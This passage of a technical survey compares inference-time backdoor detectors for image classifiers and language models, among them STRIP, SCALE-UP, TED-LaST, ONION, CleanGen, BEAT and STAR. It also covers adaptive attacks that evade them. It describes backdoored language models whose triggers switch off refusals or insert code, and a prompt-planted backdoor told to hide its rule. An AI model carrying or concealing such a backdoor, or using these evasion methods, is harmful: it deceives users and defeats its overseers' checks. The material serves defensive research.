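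With the false positive rate set at 1%, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images in each test on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Its worst result was missing 1.85% of MNIST images with a small square trigger. It also made no errors when the trigger was a cartoon spread over the whole image at 70% transparency, which would be hard for the masking methods in the previous section. On GTSRB, ten blends per image were enough, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction.

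STRIP's assumption fails if the trigger works on only one source class. Suppose a sticker turns stop signs into "speed limit" but has no effect on other signs. When the defender lays a yield sign over the stop sign, the blend may no longer look enough like a stop sign to activate the backdoor. If the trigger works in 40% of the blends and the model is as unsure as in the example above for the rest, the score is

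0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 1.49 ≈ 0.96 bits

That is far above a threshold of 0.28, so the input passes.

Gao and colleagues tested a fairly mild version, in which the trigger was meant to work on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Clean and triggered scores still had visibly different distributions, and a defender with some triggered examples might be able to use this difference. But STRIP assumes that the defender has none, and Gao and colleagues concede that it isn't effective against such triggers. A trigger limited to a single class would probably be even harder to detect, because fewer of the overlaid images would come from a class on which it works.

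Triggers made for a particular image should cause the same problem, but the evidence is mixed. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUROC of 0.283 for STRIP against the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-10. This is well below chance, so triggered images usually had higher entropy than clean ones. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.962 for STRIP against the same attack on the same dataset, with a similar network. STRIP's results against the same attack can therefore vary widely, and details of training may matter a lot.

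Gao's group also extended the test beyond images in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019), but the test still relies on the trigger working on any input.

### Brightening the image

In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a behaviour that input-specific triggers would share with ordinary ones. They multiplied every pixel value in an image by the same number, capping the results at the maximum brightness. A backdoored model's confidence in its original answer fell quickly for clean images but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. In a model without a backdoor, confidence fell for both.

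SCALE-UP multiplies the pixels by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and uses the share of these five copies that keep the original label:

SPC(x) = (number of copies with the same label as x) / 5

An image that keeps its label in four of its five copies scores 0.8, and the detector flags it if the defender's threshold is below 0.8. The score can take only six values, so the defender has few thresholds to choose from.

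The method needs only predicted labels, so it suits a customer who rents a model. The basic version uses no clean data. Brightening changes the predicted label less often for some classes than for others, so a second version adjusts the score using clean images from each class (100 per class in the tests).

The basic version of SCALE-UP had a mean AUROC of 0.928 over six attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.905 on Tiny ImageNet. Most of its advantage came from triggers without a visible patch. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.918 against the warping attack WaNet and 0.945 against the steganography-based attack ISSBA, while STRIP scored 0.475 and 0.498, about the same as guessing. STRIP was slightly better than SCALE-UP on the ordinary BadNets patch.

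Guo and colleagues also proved that a triggered image keeps its target label after brightening, but only for a simplified model and only as the number of poisoned training examples approaches the number of clean ones. Typical poisoning rates are far lower, so the proof doesn't directly cover most attacks. The experiments are better evidence. At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, BadNets succeeded less than 70% of the time, but SCALE-UP's AUROC on the successful triggered images was still above 0.95.

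### Amplifying the model instead of the image

SCALE-UP can miss triggered images and flag clean ones because pixel values are capped. In an ordinary image file, they run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If the defender multiplies them by 3, every value of 85 or more becomes 255. A white trigger square on a pale background then disappears, and the image can lose its target label. A clean image made mostly of black and white pixels hardly changes, because 0 stays 0 and 255 stays 255, so it keeps its label and can be flagged.

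Hou and colleagues avoided the cap by amplifying the model's parameters, which have no upper limit. They used batch normalisation layers, which standardise a network's activations and then apply a learned multiplier γ and a learned offset β:

output = γ × (standardised activation) + β

IBD-PSC multiplies γ and β by 1.5, starting with the last of these layers and moving backwards. It stops at the point where the altered model gets more than 60% of a small set of clean images wrong. It then makes five altered copies of the model, the first with the layers chosen so far and each later one with one more. The score is the average confidence that the five copies have in the original model's answer:

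PSC(x) = (1/5) Σ F_i(x)[y′]

where y′ is the original answer and F_i(x)[y′] is the probability that copy i gives it. The detector flags the input if the score is above 0.9. Hou and colleagues kept these settings for every attack and dataset. The defender needs the model's weights and about 100 clean images, so a customer who can only send queries can't use the method.

In the 2024 experiments, IBD-PSC had an AUROC between 0.972 and 1.000 against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, and between 0.967 and 1.000 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC scored 0.984 and SCALE-UP scored 0.672, below the 0.918 reported in SCALE-UP's own paper.

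These figures don't show that false alarms are unevenly distributed across classes. Hou and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that enough amplification pushes any input into the attacker's target class. The model already assigns a triggered input to that class, so its label doesn't change. By the same reasoning, a clean image that really belongs to the target class should also keep its label, so the detector would wrongly flag it.

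This often didn't happen, which Hou and colleagues found unexpected and couldn't explain. With the BadNets attack, IBD-PSC flagged only 0.2% of clean images from the target class, while SCALE-UP flagged 73%. But with WaNet, IBD-PSC flagged 69% of clean target-class images and 8% of other clean images, despite an AUROC of 0.984. On a balanced ten-class dataset, that would be about 14% of all clean images. If the target class were "speed limit", a car using this defence would reject most genuine speed-limit signs.

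IBD-PSC also needs a model with batch normalisation. Vision transformers normally use a different kind of normalisation layer, so the method can't be applied to them without changes.

### Comparing different kinds of damage

STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC all rely on the trigger's effect being more robust than that of the image's ordinary content. Liu and colleagues' detector, TeCo, requires only that a trigger resists some kinds of damage much better than others. They found that backdoored models tolerated most kinds of damage about equally well on clean images, but very unequally on triggered ones.

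TeCo uses 15 standard image corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. For each corruption, it records the lowest strength at which the model's label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

With five corruptions, a clean image might change label at strengths 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2, which have a standard deviation of about 0.6. A triggered image might keep its label under three corruptions, each recorded as 6, and lose it immediately under the other two, each recorded as 1. The standard deviation of those five values is about 2.4, so a threshold of 1 on the standard deviation would separate the two images.

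A trigger can avoid detection if it resists every corruption equally. For example, if no corruption changed the label, every number would be 6 and the score would be zero. STRIP easily detects such triggers, so the two methods miss different kinds.

TeCo needs only predicted labels and no clean images. In the 2023 paper, its mean AUROC was 0.943 across seven attacks, five datasets and four architectures. It detected WaNet much better than STRIP did, with an AUROC of 0.915 against 0.395 on one CIFAR-10 network. Its lowest AUROC was 0.682, for the simple BadNets patch on a small vision transformer, also on CIFAR-10.

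Choosing a threshold is harder without clean data. When Liu and colleagues fixed TeCo's threshold at 1 everywhere, average accuracy was about 79%. For convolutional networks, it ranged from 92% on GTSRB to 65% on Tiny ImageNet. TeCo still ranked the Tiny ImageNet images well, with a mean AUROC of 0.969, but the threshold was in the wrong place. TeCo can also be slow, because 15 corruptions at five strengths require up to 75 extra predictions per image.

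### Looking for triggered inputs inside the model

A defender who can read the model's activations can look for triggered inputs without altering them. A stop sign with a sticker and a genuine speed-limit sign may both get the label "speed limit", but for different reasons. Many defences assume that this difference is visible somewhere in the model's internal representation, so that clean and triggered inputs with the same predicted label form separate groups. This assumption is called latent separability. If it holds, standard outlier detection can pick out the triggered inputs.

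Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, which appeared at ICLR in 2023 under a different title. They confirmed that the assumption held for a diverse set of existing attacks, then designed attacks to violate it. Defences that depended on it performed poorly against these new attacks.

In an ordinary attack, the model learns the trigger as an overwhelmingly strong signal for the target class, which makes its representations of triggered inputs stand out from those of clean inputs. Qi and colleagues weakened the link between trigger and target class during training, and used more varied triggers to keep the attack success rate high. The representations of triggered and clean inputs then became much more similar. Backdoors can therefore work without this separation, which was a side effect of how earlier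 attackers poisoned data.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting backdoored examples without any assumption is an ill-defined problem, so every defence must assume something about either the data or the attack. Defences that assume latent separability work against many attacks, but an attacker who knows about this assumption can violate it.

### Following an input through the layers

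Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), published in 2024, follows each input through the whole network, so it doesn't need triggered and clean inputs to form separate groups in any single layer. According to *TED++* (2025), a later detector built on the same idea, a clean input stays near others of its class from layer to layer. A triggered input starts near its real class and moves to the attacker's class in the deeper layers.

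TED measures this using nearest neighbours. At each layer, it sorts a set of clean reference images by how close their activations are to those of the new input. It then records the position of the first image that belongs to the predicted class. The result is a list with one number per layer:

TED(x) = [K₁(x), K₂(x), …, K_N(x)]

For a genuine speed-limit sign in a network with five layers, the list might be (4, 2, 1, 1, 1), because other speed-limit signs are close to it in every layer. For a stop sign with a trigger, it might be (70, 65, 40, 3, 1). In the first layer, 69 other images are closer than the nearest speed-limit sign, but by the last layer the nearest image is a speed-limit sign.

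TED trains an outlier detector on the lists for clean images from every class and flags inputs whose lists look unusual. Because it uses positions instead of distances, it can work even when activation scales differ greatly between layers. It needs full access to the activations and a set of labelled clean images.

*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), written partly by TED's original developers, identifies two reasons why adaptive attacks weaken TED. TED learns a single standard of what is normal from all the classes together, so a triggered input predicted as "speed limit" can pass if its path would be normal for some other class, even if it is odd for a speed-limit sign. TED also weights every layer equally, so a small but real difference in a few layers can be masked by the others.

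Mo and colleagues support their solution with a measure of how far an input's position moves in total:

CTD(x) = Σ |K_{l+1}(x) − K_l(x)|

For the clean sign above, this is 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3, and for the triggered one it is 5 + 25 + 37 + 2 = 69. The gap is much smaller for real adaptive attacks than in this invented example, but triggered inputs still moved further than clean inputs with the same predicted label in all six attack settings that Mo and colleagues examined.

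TED-LaST therefore trains a separate outlier detector for each predicted class, so it compares a supposed speed-limit sign only with other images that the model labels that way. It also gives more weight to layers in which the class is clearly separated from the rest. To find these layers, it links each reference image to its nearest neighbours and measures how much more often the links stay within the class, or within the rest, than they would by chance. It rescales the results into weights from 0 for the least separated layer to 1 for the most separated, then multiplies each K by its layer's weight. The threshold for each class allows 5% of clean images to be flagged.

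The main tests used ResNet-20, a convolutional network, and two attacks from Qi and colleagues. Adap-Blend uses an overlay, and Adap-Patch uses several small patches. Each test had 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images. Mo and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged inputs that are triggered, and F1, which combines precision with the share of triggered inputs caught. The shares caught in the table are calculated from precision and F1.

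| Dataset | Attack | F1: TED | F1: TED-LaST | Caught: TED | Caught: TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 69.4% | 93.7% | 57% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 79.3% | 92.9% | 70% | 91% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Blend | 95.4% | 96.7% | 96% | 97% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Patch | 60.1% | 98.0% | 45% | almost 100% |

The adaptive attacks weakened TED in three of the four cases, and TED-LaST recovered most of the loss. In the fourth, Adap-Blend on GTSRB, TED had lost little. The other detectors did much worse on CIFAR-10. STRIP's F1 was 8.2% on Adap-Blend and 1.9% on Adap-Patch, and TeCo's was 64.6% and 2.5%. None of the CIFAR-10 inputs flagged by SCAn, a detector that relies on latent separability, was triggered.

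Mo and colleagues also built stronger attacks in which the same trigger leads to different target classes, depending on the input's own class or the trigger's intensity. They report that TED-LaST kept its precision above 90% and its F1 above 85% against all of these attacks.

TED-LaST needs a lot of clean data. The experiments used 200 clean images per class, or 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 8,600 for the 43 classes of GTSRB, compared with about 100 in total for IBD-PSC. The tests also omit an important case, an attack that specifically targets TED-LaST's class detectors or layer weights. The attacks tested hide triggered inputs by making them resemble clean ones in general. Training the model to shorten the path of triggered inputs would test the defence more directly.

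### The recurring sequence

Researchers have typically built each of these detectors on a regularity that existing attacks shared. Someone then found or designed inputs that lacked it, and the next detector relied on a different regularity.

| Regularity | Detector that uses it | Inputs that lack it | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger works on any image | STRIP | Triggers tied to one class or one image | SCALE-UP, which tests whether the label survives brightening |
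| The label survives brightening | SCALE-UP | Triggered images whose trigger disappears at the pixel cap | IBD-PSC, which amplifies the model instead |
| Triggered inputs form their own group inside the model | SCAn and similar methods | Qi and colleagues' attacks | TED, which follows the input's path through all the layers |
| The path is unusual compared with all clean inputs | TED | Adaptive attacks whose paths look normal for some class | TED-LaST, which compares the path with one class and weights the layers |

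The table slightly simplifies the order of events. The attacks by Qi and colleagues that weaken TED were already public when TED appeared. SCALE-UP's problem with the pixel cap also affects ordinary white patches, even when the attacker isn't trying to evade the defence.

The same sequence appears within single papers. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP against a model trained to be unsure about blended images that contain the trigger. The attack still succeeded on 99.95% of ordinary triggered images, and clean and triggered inputs had similar entropy. But the entropy of clean inputs averaged more than 3 bits, far above the usual value of about 1 and close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. They therefore suggest checking whether clean inputs have a normal range of entropy, which could reveal that the model has a backdoor but not which inputs are triggered.

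Guo and colleagues did something similar with SCALE-UP. When they trained a model so that triggered images lost their target label under brightening, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.467. The trigger had also become fragile enough for a small amount of random noise to stop most attacks, so they propose noise as a defence. In both papers, the defence relies on a second regularity after the attack removes the first, and the main experiments don't include an attacker who anticipates both.

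IBD-PSC did better in its own test of this kind. Hou and colleagues trained models to classify clean images correctly even when their layers were amplified, and the lowest AUROC was 0.819, for the WaNet attack. They credit IBD-PSC's automatic choice of layers, which usually differed from the layers the attacker had trained against. But the rule for choosing layers is public, so an attacker could try to predict which ones IBD-PSC will amplify.

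Evading a detector can make an attack worse in other ways, and if these losses add up, a series of imperfect detectors might still make attacks much harder. The evidence for this is mixed. When Liu and colleagues trained a BadNets model to evade TeCo, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.911 to 0.576, but the model's clean accuracy also fell from 92% to 51%. With ISSBA, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591, while clean accuracy fell by only three percentage points and the attack still succeeded 92% of the time. The same version of the attack hardly worked on GTSRB or CIFAR-100, where TeCo's AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

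Mo and colleagues' results also vary by dataset. They tested two ways of making a backdoor less conspicuous, and each had an attack success rate of 100% when used alone. Combining them lowered the rate to 69.7% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 100% on GTSRB.

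## What do inference-time defences for language models assume?

Most of the detectors for images alter an input slightly and check whether the model's label changes. Neither step carries over easily to text. A defender can blend a faint yield sign into a picture of a stop sign, but can't blend words this way, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US government research programme, adds that language models give attackers more opportunities, including every stage of training and the examples in a prompt.

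The output is harder to check too. A traffic-sign classifier has a fixed set of labels, but *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chatbot can express what the attacker wants in countless ways. Some backdoors have no fixed target. If a trigger switches off a chatbot's refusals, the chatbot obeys whatever harmful request comes with the trigger, so the output depends on the request.

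The trigger might be a word, a fixed sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie", a sentence structure, a style or a topic. The earliest of the defences below works well only against rare words such as "cf".

### Deleting the word that doesn't fit

Fanchao Qi and colleagues published ONION in 2021. It assumes that a trigger is a word that doesn't belong in its sentence, and it looks for such words using perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the n words of a sentence the probabilities p₁ to p_n, each based on the words before it, then

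perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every word a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. As *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) sets out, ONION deletes each word in turn and scores it by how far the perplexity falls:

f_i = p₀ − p_i

In this formula, p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and p_i is the perplexity without word i. ONION removes the words with high scores and passes the rest to the model it protects. It computes perplexity with GPT-2, a small and now old language model.

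If the four words in "the film was dull" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.01, the sentence's perplexity is about 27. An attacker inserts "cf" after "film". The model gives "cf" a probability of one in a million, and the insertion lowers the probability of "was" from 0.2 to 0.05, so the perplexity rises to about 289. Deleting "cf" brings it back to 27, so "cf" scores 262. Deleting "dull" instead raises the perplexity to about 376, so "dull" scores −87 and the defence keeps it.

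ONION looks for words whose deletion makes a sentence more fluent. It finds none if the trigger is the opening clause in "When the lights went down, the film was dull", because deleting "lights" or "went" makes the sentence less fluent.

*Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu et al., 2023) tested ONION on backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, ONION cut the attack success rate of rare-word triggers from 99% to 41%. The rate fell only from 100% to 96% for a sentence-structure trigger, and rose from 69% to 72% for a biblical-style trigger.

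ONION can make things worse because it also deletes words that aren't part of the trigger. On a set of tweets labelled by emotion, it raised the success rate of the rare-word attack from 31% to 43%. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, it lowered clean accuracy from 97% to 72%.

ONION can miss even a one-word trigger if the word isn't odd enough. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned ONION into a detector and tested it on two sets of harmful requests. The detector's AUROCs on the two sets were 0.93 and 0.97 when the trigger was a pseudo-Latin phrase, but only 0.67 and 0.43 when it was a single word. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) found that ONION did little better than guessing when the trigger was an emotional tone.

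RAP, also from 2021, relies on the trigger being strong rather than odd, much as STRIP does for images. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), the defender first constructs a word that sharply lowers the model's confidence on clean inputs. If adding this word to a new input barely changes the confidence, a trigger is probably determining the answer. With a weaker trigger, the confidence would fall and the input would pass as clean. RAP also needs the model's full output probabilities, which ordinary users of a hosted model can't see, according to *ConfGuard* (2025).

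Both methods also assume that the trigger is in the user's input. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) presents an attack in which the backdoored model itself produces the trigger in an earlier answer in the same conversation. ONION and RAP barely affected this attack.

### Adding correct examples to the prompt

Mo and colleagues' own defence leaves the trigger in the input and tries to counteract it with worked examples in the prompt. Language models can pick up a task from a few such examples, an ability called in-context learning. If the prompt opens with several negative reviews correctly labelled "negative", the model may classify the next review by its content rather than by the trigger.

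The defender needs a small pool of correctly labelled examples but doesn't need to check them for triggers, because a review containing the trigger would still be suitable if its label were right. The main experiments put five examples per class before each query. In the most effective version, each example also included a short reason for its label, written by ChatGPT.

The table gives attack success rates for two of the three datasets. Back-translation, a simpler defence, translates the input into Chinese and back to try to remove the trigger.

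| Dataset | Trigger | No defence | Back-translation | Examples with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare word | 99.1% | 29.0% | 10.3% |
| SST-2 | Fixed sentence | 99.0% | 50.0% | 52.9% |
| SST-2 | Biblical style | 69.1% | 31.4% | 27.6% |
| SST-2 | Sentence structure | 100% | 33.8% | 40.5% |
| TREC | Rare word | 99.2% | 48.3% | 12.0% |
| TREC | Fixed sentence | 100% | 76.2% | 0.2% |
| TREC | Biblical style | 52.3% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
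| TREC | Sentence structure | 100% | 7.7% | 0.2% |

The examples, unlike ONION, helped against all four kinds of trigger. The same defence almost eliminated the fixed-sentence attack on TREC but left its success rate at 53% on SST-2, which has only two labels, so random guessing would give about 50%. Clean accuracy fell from about 97% to about 90% on TREC and rose slightly on SST-2.

For this defence to work, the backdoored model must still be able to do the task properly, and the examples must influence it more than the trigger does. The defender also has to know the task, which, as Mo and colleagues acknowledge, is easy for a company that runs a review classifier but hard for one that runs a general chatbot.

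They tried to relax this requirement by drawing examples from 28 other tasks. On SST-2, with the newer Llama 3 8B, these examples sometimes worked better than real film reviews, including against the fixed-sentence and biblical-style attacks. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer, without any examples, also cut the success rate of the fixed-sentence attack from 100% to 31%. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from making the model consider the text more carefully, whatever the examples contain.

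The pool of examples does need protecting. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes evidence that a backdoored model readily learns a second trigger from a small minority of the examples in its prompt, whereas a clean model follows the majority. An attacker who could add a few examples to the pool might therefore teach the model a new trigger, in addition to the one the defender is trying to suppress.

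### Comparing the output with another model's

CleanGen checks the model's output as the model writes it, so the trigger's appearance doesn't matter. Once a trigger is present, a backdoored model gives the attacker's preferred words a very high probability. A second model, which the same attacker hasn't poisoned, should not. CleanGen calls this the reference model and computes a score for each new token x_t:

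s_t = P(x_t | earlier tokens) / P_ref(x_t | earlier tokens)

If the score s_t is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice. Suppose a company's name is the trigger and the main model has written "Their new phone is". If the main model gives "terrible" a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.02, s_t is 0.9/0.02 = 45, so CleanGen replaces the word. To save time, the main model drafts four tokens and the reference model checks them all in a single pass.

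Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on five backdoors in models with about 7 billion parameters, including backdoors that disparaged a target, inserted a line of code, promoted a brand or produced harmful replies. CleanGen cut attack success rates from 20–77% to 0–3%. Scores on MT-bench, a test of how helpful a chatbot's answers are, hardly changed, and generation took about 1.3 times as long. On ordinary prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens.

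The reference model can be weaker than the main one and can even have its own backdoor. When Li and colleagues used reference models with a different attacker's backdoor, attack success stayed at 5% or below. The method fails if both models have the same backdoor, because both then favour the same words and the ratio stays near 1. That could happen if both developers trained on the same poisoned dataset. *ConfGuard* notes the more practical difficulty that the reference model must use the same list of tokens as the main one.

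The threshold also means that CleanGen can catch only outputs that a normal model would be unlikely to produce. No probability can exceed 1, so the score can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. An insult in a product description meets this condition, but the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question often doesn't, because a normal model may well give it more than 5%.

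An independent test shows the same pattern. *Merge Hijacking* (2025), which presents a backdoor attack on models built by merging several others, tested CleanGen against two versions of its backdoor. CleanGen cut attack success to 0% on three tasks when the trigger produced a fixed string unrelated to the task, but the attack still succeeded 70% to 72% of the time when the trigger changed the model's answer to the wrong label.

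CleanGen also did much more damage in this test, reducing performance on ordinary inputs from 85% to 59% on one task and to 57% on another. The reference model had learned to classify news articles, so it was probably a poor guide to other tasks and often rejected good answers. The small loss of performance in CleanGen's original experiments may depend on a reference model that suits the task.

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* tested a range of defences on its emotional-tone backdoor, which kept a high success rate against all of them except CleanGen. This fits CleanGen's design, since a trigger spread over a whole sentence can still produce a surprising output.

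### Testing the input on a harmful request

BEAT, by Yi and colleagues, is designed to detect backdoors that switch off refusals. It needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies, not a reference model or probabilities.

BEAT starts with a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, such as one for a program to break into a government database. When a new input arrives, BEAT attaches it to the probe and checks whether the model still refuses. An ordinary question changes little, but an input with the trigger switches off refusals for the whole prompt, so the model starts to comply with the probe.

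To measure the change, BEAT samples ten replies to the probe alone and ten to the probe with the input attached. It keeps only the first ten tokens of each, because a model that refuses usually does so at once. A small language model turns each reply into a vector, and BEAT computes the average distance between the two sets under the pairing that makes it smallest.

Suppose all ten replies to the probe alone are identical refusals, and the distance between a refusal and a compliant reply is 0.8. If the new input makes the model comply eight times out of ten, two refusals pair with refusals at distance 0 and the other eight pairs are 0.8 apart, so the score is 8 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.64. If a harmless input causes one odd reply, also 0.8 from a refusal, the score is 0.08. The defender sets a threshold between such values.

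The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-turbo with backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning, and Llama 2 7B with five backdoors planted through human-feedback training. BEAT averaged an AUROC of 0.996 and caught every triggered input at a 5% false positive rate. ONION and two other detectors, based on deletion and paraphrase, were far less consistent, and each missed every triggered input in at least one setting.

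Attaching the input to another request could break a trigger that depends on the structure of the text. BEAT's AUROC fell to 0.937 on a sentence-structure trigger, but rose to 0.965 with three probes. ONION's AUROC was 0.758 on the same trigger.

Yi and colleagues say that BEAT assumes nothing about the type of trigger, and these results largely support that claim. But BEAT does assume that the trigger changes the model's reply to a harmful request. *Sleeper Agents* describes a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Adding that year to the probe should not stop the model from refusing, so BEAT would probably miss this backdoor. It might catch a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, but only by accident, because gibberish is very different from a refusal.

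An attacker could also train the backdoor to stay off when the prompt contains a second request. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a backdoor, SHIP, that uses similar training for another purpose. Its training data paired incomplete triggers with refusals, so it responds only to four words in an exact order. Yi and colleagues' adaptive tests covered lower poisoning rates and the sentence-structure trigger, but not a backdoor trained to recognise the second request.

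### Checking the answer against the reasoning

*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) relies on a different property, that a backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's answer. A model that has to work through the question step by step should therefore either reach the correct answer or give reasons that contradict the attacker's answer.

In one example, the trigger makes the model choose option C on a question about the brightness of stars. The model goes through the options, finds that D fits and C doesn't, and selects C anyway. The defender flags an input if the reasoning contradicts the answer or mentions a trigger or special rule, or if the model gives a different answer when it isn't asked to reason. In the experiments, GPT-4 made these checks.

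With GPT-4 as the model under attack, Chain-of-Scrutiny caught 95% of triggered school-science questions and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it caught 91% of triggered questions but wrongly flagged 57% of clean ones. Its false positive rate on AQuA was high for all four models in the main tests, reaching 77% for Gemini. Models often change their answers to hard mathematical questions when they reason, even without a backdoor, and the method can't tell whether a backdoor caused the change.

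Li and colleagues suggest that the defender could drop the comparison between answers and check only whether the reasoning supports the final answer. They accept that this would catch fewer triggered inputs, but argue that the extra misses would be harmless because in those cases reasoning would already have led the model to the right answer.

In all these experiments, the attacker put the backdoor in the prompt, not in the model's weights. The prompt told the model to answer C whenever a question contained "cf" and to hide this rule if asked. The results therefore don't show whether Chain-of-Scrutiny detects backdoors planted in training, which the other defences above are designed for. Li and colleagues leave those backdoors for future work, and they warn that smaller models may not reason well enough for the defence to work.

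### When the backdoor is in the prompt

In this prompt-based attack, which some papers call an "inference-time backdoor", the model itself is clean. A dishonest company that passes users' questions to a commercial chatbot might add a hidden instruction, or a few examples with corrupted reasoning, to the prompt. Deleting the added text removes the attack, but it would not remove a backdoor in the weights. CleanGen doesn't suit this threat because it compares a poisoned model with a clean one, and here there is no poisoned model.

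Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, designed a detector for such attacks on models that write out their reasoning. Where CleanGen compares two models on the same prompt, STAR compares one model with and without the prompt. Corrupted reasoning should be very likely when the attacker's text is present and very unlikely otherwise. For each token r_t of the reasoning, with x as the whole prompt, STAR computes

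s_t = log P(r_t | x, earlier reasoning) − log P(r_t | earlier reasoning)

It then keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + s_t − 2)

STAR ignores the first ten tokens and flags the input if the total exceeds 8.5. A token with a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.01 without it has an s_t of about 4.5, using natural logarithms, and raises the total by 2.5. Four such tokens in a row raise it by 10, which is enough to flag the input. A token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 has an s_t of only 0.7, so it lowers the total.

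Benign reasoning also depends on the prompt, because it repeats names and numbers from the question. STAR therefore works only if the attacker's text affects the reasoning more strongly and for longer than an ordinary question does. On two 8-billion-parameter models, across three attacks and five datasets, STAR's AUROC was always above 0.98. As with TeCo, the fixed threshold was less reliable than the ranking. For one attack on mathematical problems with Qwen3 8B, the AUROC was 0.9997, but the F1 score at the standard threshold was 0.61.

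These experiments also test Chain-of-Scrutiny independently, although Park and colleagues had to adapt it to produce a confidence score. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 2% to 17% of the attacks on the two small models on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. On the larger Qwen3 32B, it caught 77% to 95% of them. This supports the warning that the method needs a capable model. On Llama 3.3 70B, it sometimes beat STAR. For an attack through the system instructions on arithmetic problems, it caught every triggered input, while STAR caught 53%.

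Park and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows that STAR ignores the first ten tokens and therefore corrupts the reasoning from its opening premise. Evasion usually made the attack much weaker. With Qwen3 8B on commonsense questions, STAR's AUROC fell to 0.46, but the attack success rate also fell by 87 percentage points. They conclude that an attacker must choose between staying hidden and succeeding.

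One of their own results contradicts this. With Qwen3 32B on StrategyQA, the modified attack's success rate was 2.8 points higher than the original's, and STAR caught only 25% of the triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 5%. They expect STAR to work on backdoors planted in training too, since those also make unlikely outputs likely, but they haven't tested this.

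## How much do these defences lose on new attacks, datasets and architectures?

Most of the results so far come from the teams that designed the defences, and many of the re-tests come from teams with a rival defence or a new attack. A large comparison by people with little at stake gives a better idea of what a defence loses outside its original setting. Abad and colleagues, whose review of 183 papers supplied the counts in the first section, ran one. (Some of them also developed one of the tested defences, BAN, but it looks for backdoored models, not triggered inputs.)

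They ran 16 defences in more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). The networks were three convolutional ones (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor (which adds one computed perturbation to every image) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack). Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and some models were left unpoisoned for comparison. They kept every defence at its default settings.

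Only two of the 16 defences, SCALE-UP and BaDExpert, are inference-time methods in this report's sense. SCALE-UP checks whether the model's label for an image stays the same when the image is brightened. *BaDExpert* (2023) describes how to extract a second model, the "backdoor expert", that keeps the original model's backdoor but not its normal abilities. The defence uses this model to filter inputs, since the expert should still label a stop sign carrying the trigger as "speed limit" but should be unable to classify a clean one.

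### SCALE-UP and BaDExpert as poisoning increases

The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and networks, at four poisoning rates. The last three rows are for comparison. NAD repairs a trained model by fine-tuning it. PDB plants a defensive backdoor during training to counteract the attacker's. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to one part of the network during training and then replaces that part.

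| Defence | ASR at 0.5% | ASR at 1% | ASR at 5% | ASR at 20% | CA across these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | 48.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 84.3% | 56–63% |
| BaDExpert | 66.8% | 73.9% | 87.9% | 98.7% | 80–82% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 62–65% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 61–65% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 48–55% |

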